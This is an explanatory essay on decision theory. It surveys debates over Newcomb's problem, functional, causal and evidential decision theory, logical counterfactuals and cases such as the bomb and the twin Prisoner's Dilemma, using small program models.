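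This makes the value of an action depend on who is judging it. A program that always outputs Low can still compare High with Med if it has not yet worked out its own output, but an observer who has read its code cannot compare them in the same way, as the failed proof search showed. Taylor saw this as the main problem with nonrealism, because it makes judging whether another agent chose well difficult.

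Abram Demski, replying to her, objected to the use of material conditionals. Suppose an updateless agent evaluates doing a after observing o by conditioning on "if I observe o, I do a". That statement is true whenever the agent does not observe o. If o has a probability of 50%, and the agent thinks it would respond with a only 10% of the time, the statement has a probability of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Conditioning on it lowers the probability of o from 50% to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If o is bad news, a looks like a good response merely because the agent is unlikely to choose it.

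Taylor answered that her agent would already have observed o before choosing, which removes the distortion. But an agent that updates on o refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski also thought nonrealists should use conditional probabilities and treat them as basic instead of defining them as ratios. An agent could then assign a definite probability to what follows from an action it is certain not to take. He believes this would solve the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

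### Letting the source code vary

Taylor's other alternative gives up the assumption that the robot would have had the same code. If it had responded to "your code is A" by doing Y, its policy would have been different, so its code could not have been A and it would have read something else, perhaps B. This involves no contradiction, but it makes what the robot reads at the start depend on what it would do later. Meulemans and colleagues have their agents reason similarly. When such an agent considers an action that its policy never takes, it concludes that taking it would mean living in a different universe.

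Demski doubted that this solved anything. For the code to be different, the programmers must have written something else, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor accepted that the differences would extend into the past, and expected them to trace back to different laws of physics, initial conditions or random events.

Demski then asked whether worlds like that are any guide to good decisions. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and always found the $10 on the left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world in which an agent with its history goes right. Such worlds may be so unusual that going right pays $100 in many of them, and the agent would then go right and get $5. Taylor replied that a logical counterfactual is even stranger, because it requires a program that correctly maximises its payoff to choose the smaller one. She found it easier to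 imagine that the program is not a perfect maximiser.

Another participant suggested changing as little as possible, so that the alternative to A would be A′, which is identical except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor agreed that this was one way to do it, and that her proposal did not determine which alternative code to use. In the world with two predictors, the red box would be empty if the agent ran A′. What happens to the blue box depends on whether a world where the agent runs A′ also has a different `agent2`.

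Taylor has since moved back towards nonrealism, partly because of a model she built in linear logic, where using a premise consumes it. In her model of the five-and-ten problem, the agent can exchange its starting position for $5 or for $10, but only once. While planning, it can construct a proof for either exchange, but no proof contains both, so there is never a fact about what each of them would have produced. The agent also cannot derive its action from its code in advance, because it learns what the code outputs only by acting.

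One reader asked what linear logic added to existing solutions, and pointed out that if an agent could use the fact "my program outputs 'one box'" only once, it could not apply it to both the prediction and the choice. Taylor's model avoids this problem by letting the agent reuse facts about what programs output.

### Does substituting another policy avoid the problem?

Beren (2026), in *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search*, argues that much of this difficulty comes from the notation. If we write the environment as a program, Env, that takes a policy as input, FDT is just the search for the policy that maximises Env(policy). Logical dependence then means only that the environment calls the same function more than once, which is common in programming.

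The substitution is certainly well defined. Running Env on a two-boxing policy does not require a one-boxing program to return 2. But the world with two predictors can be turned into a program of this kind in three ways:

| Lines that call `policy()` | Payoff for returning 1 | Payoff for returning 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `action` only | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| `action` and `red` | $1,000,000 | $501,000 |
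| `action`, `red` and `blue` | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The last column contains the same three answers as before. All three programs give the same earnings for the actual agent, so watching it play will never show which of them is correct. The modeller has to choose, as in the earlier versions of Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar shortcut in 2017, in which an agent asks "What if I made my decisions using a different function?" and imitates whichever function does best. They concluded that this is no easier. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function would predict the substitute instead, so it still needs to know how those predictions would change if its own function behaved differently.

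The same issue comes up with ordinary facts. In another of Icard's examples, students often forget to bring pencils to an exam, but today there are enough for everyone. If someone always supplies one pencil per student, there would still have been enough with five more students, but if there just happened to be enough, there might not have been. A program that takes the number of students as its input can represent either case, and both are consistent with there being enough pencils today.

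Beren acknowledges not addressing how to construct the environment program, and says that every decision theory has this problem. CDT does need a causal graph, but experiments can help to establish one. An engineer could experiment here too, by installing different programs in the agent's file and watching the boxes. With a two-boxing program in the file, the red box would be empty and the blue box would still be full. This result would support the middle row of the table, but FDT requires the last row.

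An engineer choosing which program to install faces a different question from an agent choosing what to return. Suppose the blue box is the only opaque box and `agent2` returns 1. An engineer who can replace the agent's code should install a program that returns 2, because `agent2` will fill the box anyway and the new program will collect another $1,000. An agent that follows FDT and knows that `agent2` computes the same function as it does will return 1. Soares and Fallenstein drew the same distinction for the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Programmers should make an agent defect if they can change its code after someone has copied it, but they should make it cooperate if they are writing the code that both copies will run.

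## Does the program model settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem?

An engineer who installs a program before Newcomb's predictor arrives should install one that takes one box. The predictor will run the program and put $1 million in the opaque box, whereas a two-boxing program would earn only $1,000. Everyone in the dispute accepts these figures, and some people conclude that writing the environment as a program settles it.

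They argue that the rival decision theorists all want the highest payoff and differ only in what they believe about the environment. Two-boxing is right in `newcomb_cut`, where the contestant can make a last-minute change that the predictor could not foresee, and one-boxing is right in `newcomb`, where she cannot. Anyone who knows how the prediction works then knows what to do, and no further question about rationality remains.

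### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers have long made a similar argument by asking two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, sets out a reply by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce argues that a theory of choice has to rank options from the point of view of the person choosing, and she believes that nothing she does now will change the prediction. If the opaque box holds N dollars, one-boxing is worth N dollars to her and two-boxing is worth N + 1,000. One-boxers compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, but those are the winnings of people whose opaque boxes had different contents.

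This reply also applies to the program model. The formula argmax Env(policy) compares policies, but a contestant standing in front of the boxes can no longer choose which policy the predictor examined. Joyce agrees that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should turn herself into a one-boxer if she can, and he thinks it is consistent to add that she should take both boxes once the prediction has been made. A causal theorist can therefore hold that a program may be good to have and still produce an irrational act.

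Allan Gibbard and William Harper made a related point in 1978, that a good predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding them for their expected irrationality. In one of their examples, which Neal recounts, the contestant first opens the opaque box and keeps whatever it holds, then decides whether to take the extra thousand. Turning down the thousand after finding the million looks like wasting money, yet almost everyone who finds the million is the kind of person who does so. One-boxers can reply that these people are rational, which leads back to the standoff Lewis described.

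How well a program does also depends on how we measure success. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Whatever a contestant sees, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, but one-boxers do better on average because they usually see the million. Schwarz accepts that an engineer should take this into account when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them.

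A commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* objected that such comparisons rely on worlds with zero probability. That would be true if the predictor were perfect, since a committed two-boxer would never see the million. But Schwarz, answering a similar objection from a reader of his essay, said he meant predictors that are very reliable but sometimes wrong.

### What one-boxers say they control

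Barnett agrees with Joyce that the taunt fails, but still recommends taking one box. The contestant knows that the prediction reliably tracks her choice, so Barnett thinks she should not hold the prediction fixed while comparing her options. This reasoning needs a limit, because smoking also tracks the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. Barnett bases the limit on causation, since being the kind of agent who takes one box causes the prediction, whereas being the kind who smokes does not cause the lesion.

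Another example shows how this differs from evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A psychologist who never makes mistakes finds out whether it is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a letter. He sends the letter only if the rumour is false and she would pay, or the rumour is true and she would not. As a program:

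```
def termite_letter(policy, termites):
    pays = (policy("letter") == "pay")
    letter = (pays != termites)
    loss = 1_000_000 if termites else 0
    if letter and pays:
        loss += 1_000
    return -loss
```

Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But `termites` is an input that the policy cannot change. A policy of paying loses $1,000 when the house is sound and saves nothing when it has termites, so the solver recommends refusing. Its recommendations therefore match those of EDT in Newcomb's problem and those of causal decision theory (CDT) in the letter case, as Barnett's do.

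Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend functional decision theory (FDT) in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They present a case in which they think the best action is one that causal decision theory (CDT) rejects because another action would cause a better result in every state of the world. Their argument for cooperating with a twin is that an agent who is free to cooperate or defect controls what her algorithm does. Since her twin runs the same algorithm, she also controls what the twin's algorithm does, and they think she should take this into account.

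A two-boxer can accept that the algorithms are the same and still deny that she controls a run that has already finished. Schwarz objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe such cases. Suppose a contestant can see that a box is empty. In ordinary English, if she took it, she would get an empty box, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would get a million. Schwarz suggests that they drop this claim and instead ask what would be true if FDT recommended taking the box. They would then need to explain why the answer should guide someone who can see that the box is empty.

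### A predictor that someone could build

Neal thinks the debate has gone on so long because people don't picture the predictor in concrete terms. He describes one that a rich and unscrupulous person could build today. It sorts people by traits such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, their height and their brain volume. Four yes-or-no traits give 16 categories. The predictor estimates how many people in each category take one box and bases its predictions on these figures.

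A predictor may need adjusting to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose 5% of people in group A take one box and 55% of people in group B do, and that group A contains 80% of people and group B the other 20%. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in each group, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it predicts one box for everyone in group B and for a random 13.9% of group A, it is right about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. That is well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour taking one box.

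People may not do what they say they would do, so the predictor needs data from choices made for real money. It tells a sample of people that its predictions are, say, 75% accurate, perhaps with bribed witnesses to back this up, and records their choices. If it cannot reach that accuracy using the data, it announces a lower figure to a new sample. It repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it announces.

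Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried something similar in an experiment published in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar. Shafir and Tversky later looked back at the answers and found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high, since they tested the rule on the same people they used to find it.

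EDT recommends taking one box only if the contestant believes that this accuracy applies to her. Neal shows that this belief can be reasonable, for example if she does not know which category she is in. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as it did for the philosophy student.

This predictor, like the one that looked only at a degree, never calls `policy`, so the solver recommends taking both boxes, as does Neal. But an evidentialist who doesn't know her category will still take one box, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box. She has no reason to defer to a solver that leaves out this evidence. Neal tries to persuade her through a series of cases, beginning with one where nearly everyone agrees with CDT.

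### From cigarettes to boxes

That case is the smoking lesion, where defenders of EDT can also recommend smoking if the agent notices her craving. Neal changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and has the same beliefs, and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Those with the lesion tend to follow a rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT. Wanting to smoke is no longer evidence of the lesion, but smoking still is, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal would still smoke. He asks us to imagine noticing that people who seem rational get cancer more often than people who seem irrational. He doubts that anyone would try to avoid cancer by acting in ways they considered irrational.

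The next case is an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose it fills every opaque box if most adults in Toronto would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Contestants know that either 80% or 20% would take one box, but not which. A contestant who at first thinks these equally likely, and considers herself typical, calculates

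P(80% take one box | I take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth $800,000 and taking both $201,000. But either everyone in Toronto gets the million or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal concludes that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument fails here.

An evidentialist could revive the taunt by looking at more than one city. Imagine a hundred cities of equal size. In half of them 80% of people take one box, and in the other half 20% do. Two-boxers do $1,000 better in every city, but across all the cities one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The smoking lesion has the same structure, because smoking makes people better off whether or not they have the lesion, but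 non-smokers do better overall. Anyone who would smoke in Neal's second version already trusts the comparison within groups.

Finally, Neal returns to a predictor that makes individual predictions. The contestants live in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which churches they attend and what they have read. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and the contestant does not know which. Neal argues that a contestant who knew exactly what connected her choice to the prediction would take both boxes, and that since this is true whatever the connection is, she should also take both when she doesn't know it.

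Neal reports that the philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of argument. Once the contestant learns about the connection, her choice is no longer a sign of what is in the box, so she faces a different problem. Ahmed thinks it can be rational to take one box before learning this and both boxes afterwards, and that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT.

Ahmed's position implies that an agent should sometimes refuse free information. Suppose the contestant could take a free test that would reveal the prediction, and she would then take both boxes whatever it showed. If she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, she expects $501,000 from taking the test and then both boxes. If the predictor is 80% accurate, the expected payoff under EDT from taking one box without the test is $800,000, so she should refuse the test.

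### A predictor that simulates the contestant

Neal thinks that predicting the contestant's choice with near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, would require simulating her thoughts in detail. She might change her mind because a memory surfaces or her pencil breaks, so the simulation would also have to include her surroundings. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulation would be conscious, and the contestant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation.

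In terms of `newcomb`, the contestant does not know which of the two calls to `policy` she is in. CDT considers the effect of changing her own choice while holding the other call fixed:

| The contestant is | Effect of taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|
| the real person | The real person loses $1,000 |
| the simulation | The real person gains $1,000,000 |

If each is equally likely, the average effect is

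½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500

so CDT recommends taking one box. It would do so as long as the probability of being the simulation was above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. EDT values the difference at $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy of the simulation, because it also treats her choice as evidence of what the other version does.

The CDT calculation assumes that the simulation wants the real person to get the money. If the simulation cared only about itself, its choice would not affect anything it cared about. The contestant would then choose as if she were the real person, and CDT would recommend both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and can't be sure that it isn't her.

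The advice also depends on the simulation being conscious. If it were not, a contestant could be sure she was the real person, and Neal would treat the predictor like one that uses statistics and take both boxes, even if its predictions were almost perfect. The program model does not distinguish a predictor that creates a conscious copy from one that works out the same answer without any experience. Both give the same output for every policy, so the solver recommends taking one box in either case. Neal restricts his advice to human contestants. An ordinary computer program would be easier to copy exactly, but he doubts that the right choice for it must be the same as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be one conscious being or two.

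### The bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case meant to show that FDT can recommend something absurd. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and left a note saying that it had predicted Right. As a program:

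```
def bomb(policy, error):
    prediction = policy("bomb in Left")
    if error:
        prediction = other_option(prediction)
    seen = "bomb in Left" if prediction == "Right" else "Left is empty"
    choice = policy(seen)
    if choice == "Right":
        return -100
    return DEATH if seen == "bomb in Left" else 0
```

An agent that finds Left empty should obviously take it. That leaves the question of what to do on seeing the bomb:

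| Policy on seeing the bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0 | death |
| Take Right | −$100 | $0 |

If death is as bad as losing D dollars, a policy of taking Left costs D/10²⁴ dollars on average, while one of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless D exceeds about 10²⁶, and FDT recommends it even to someone who can see the bomb.

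MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that someone who is certain what each option will give her should take the better one. Under both EDT and CDT, she should take Right. The online essay *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022) replies that the case favours FDT, whose followers save $100 almost every time and die only once in a trillion trillion cases. The two sides agree about the table but disagree about whether its first column should matter to someone who can see that taking Left would mean the predictor was wrong about her.

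In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski argued that anyone who states a decision problem must also specify how agents come to face it, and should score policies by their average result over that whole process. MacAskill objected to scoring by initial beliefs. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by her initial beliefs, yet MacAskill thinks she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that the best policy by her initial beliefs is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Initial and updated beliefs lead to the same choice here, because her response to liking hummus matters only if she does like it. In the bomb case, her response to seeing a bomb also affects whether there is one.

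Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill's story does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the prediction line should be `policy("Left is empty")`. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains the bomb. This costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, and then only $100. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends this policy, so the disagreement disappears.

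Schwarz gives a counterexample in which a father takes the predictor's place. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A follower of CDT would stay happy by not having children.

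Whether CDT does better depends on whether replacing the son's theory also replaces the father's. If the father follows FDT whatever theory his son follows, a son who follows CDT exists and has the better life. If the father follows the same theory as his son, a family of CDT followers dies out before the son is born. In a program, the father's decision would be a fixed value in the first case and a call to `policy` in the second. Schwarz describes the first case, but FDT evaluates the choice as if the second case held.

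### Which systems run the same algorithm?

Before writing `policy()` in a prediction line, a modeller has to decide that the predictor runs the agent's algorithm. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether it does. He imagines two calculators that differ only in that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning on both, the calculators run different algorithms. But if the second was made where people use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, both run the same algorithm, even though neither machine is physically any different. If the same is true of a contestant and a predictor, FDT's recommendation depends on an arbitrary interpretation.

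A defender of FDT could reply that both calculators depend on addition however we read their displays, so both displays would change if a sum had a different answer. MacAskill expects the problem to affect any account of which systems depend on the same function. Most theories of physical computation match the states of a physical system to the steps of an algorithm, and many such matches are possible. Part of the US economy might happen to match the contestant's decision algorithm, and she would then have to suppose that the economy would change along with her choice of boxes.

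*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right if we assume that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. The program model builds in this assumption by calling `policy` in both places, but we still have to show that it holds for a real predictor.

MacAskill thinks a predictor usually wouldn't run the contestant's algorithm. It could know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, or it could paint the transparent box her favourite colour. In either case, FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, but MacAskill thinks the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

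He also worries about a series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last. At some point a tiny change would make FDT switch from two boxes to one. A switch is less troubling if the two choices are equally good at that point. For example, if w is the probability that the prediction would vary with the policy, the two choices tie at w = 0.001 and neither choice's value jumps. But someone still has to say what w is for a predictor who only partly understands the contestant.

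Demski said that FDT was left partly vague on purpose because it was meant to cover a family of theories. He thought UDT was a clearer example. In a problem with one player and a known set of possible events, UDT picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the agent's initial beliefs, without having to identify other copies of its algorithm. He also argued that rival theories face similar problems when an agent is a program that can prove too much about its own actions.

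### Acts and procedures

When Newcomb's problem is written as a program, the prediction line shows whether and how the prediction depends on the policy, and the function's input shows what the solver is choosing. But the modeller chose to have the solver rank policies, and that choice doesn't settle whether a rational act is one that the best policy would produce.

MacAskill argues that a theory that defines the right act need not be the best procedure for making decisions. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who wants to win relies on rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suggests using causal expected utility to judge acts, characters and rules separately. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act even if it is best to be a cooperative person, as it may be when others can tell what someone is like and treat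 her accordingly. On his reading, FDT is mostly a standard for judging procedures, while CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so he finds it odd to treat them as direct rivals.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the two standards to agree. They argue that people would be glad to learn that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents should hide from their children. MacAskill replies that the best theory for the daughter depends on the world and on what her parent knows. If a long-dead predictor has filled the boxes, a parent who has not seen inside should hope that she follows EDT or FDT, but a parent who has seen inside should hope that she follows CDT. Sjölander's policy-maker is in a different position from either parent, because a change in what schools teach could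 affect the prediction.

Schwarz points out that an engineer could also get some of the benefits of FDT by changing what an agent wants. In his version of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. If the twin stays silent, their sentences total two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. A follower of CDT with these values therefore has no reason to confess. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

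In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned like evidentialists. They argued instead that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there, and many agreed that the same reasoning applied when both boxes were transparent. A causal theorist can accept this as a reason to commit before the prediction. She can still argue against keeping the commitment afterwards, using a principle that Schwarz presents in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* as a general basis for two-boxing. The principle rules out any act that the agent knows will leave her with less than another act she can name.

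*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes treating the reason to keep such a commitment as something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than as part of decision theory. According to the essay, this leads to the same choices in practice. Someone who takes one box to keep a commitment has the same policy as someone who does so because she thinks it is rational, so `newcomb` returns $1,000,000 for both.
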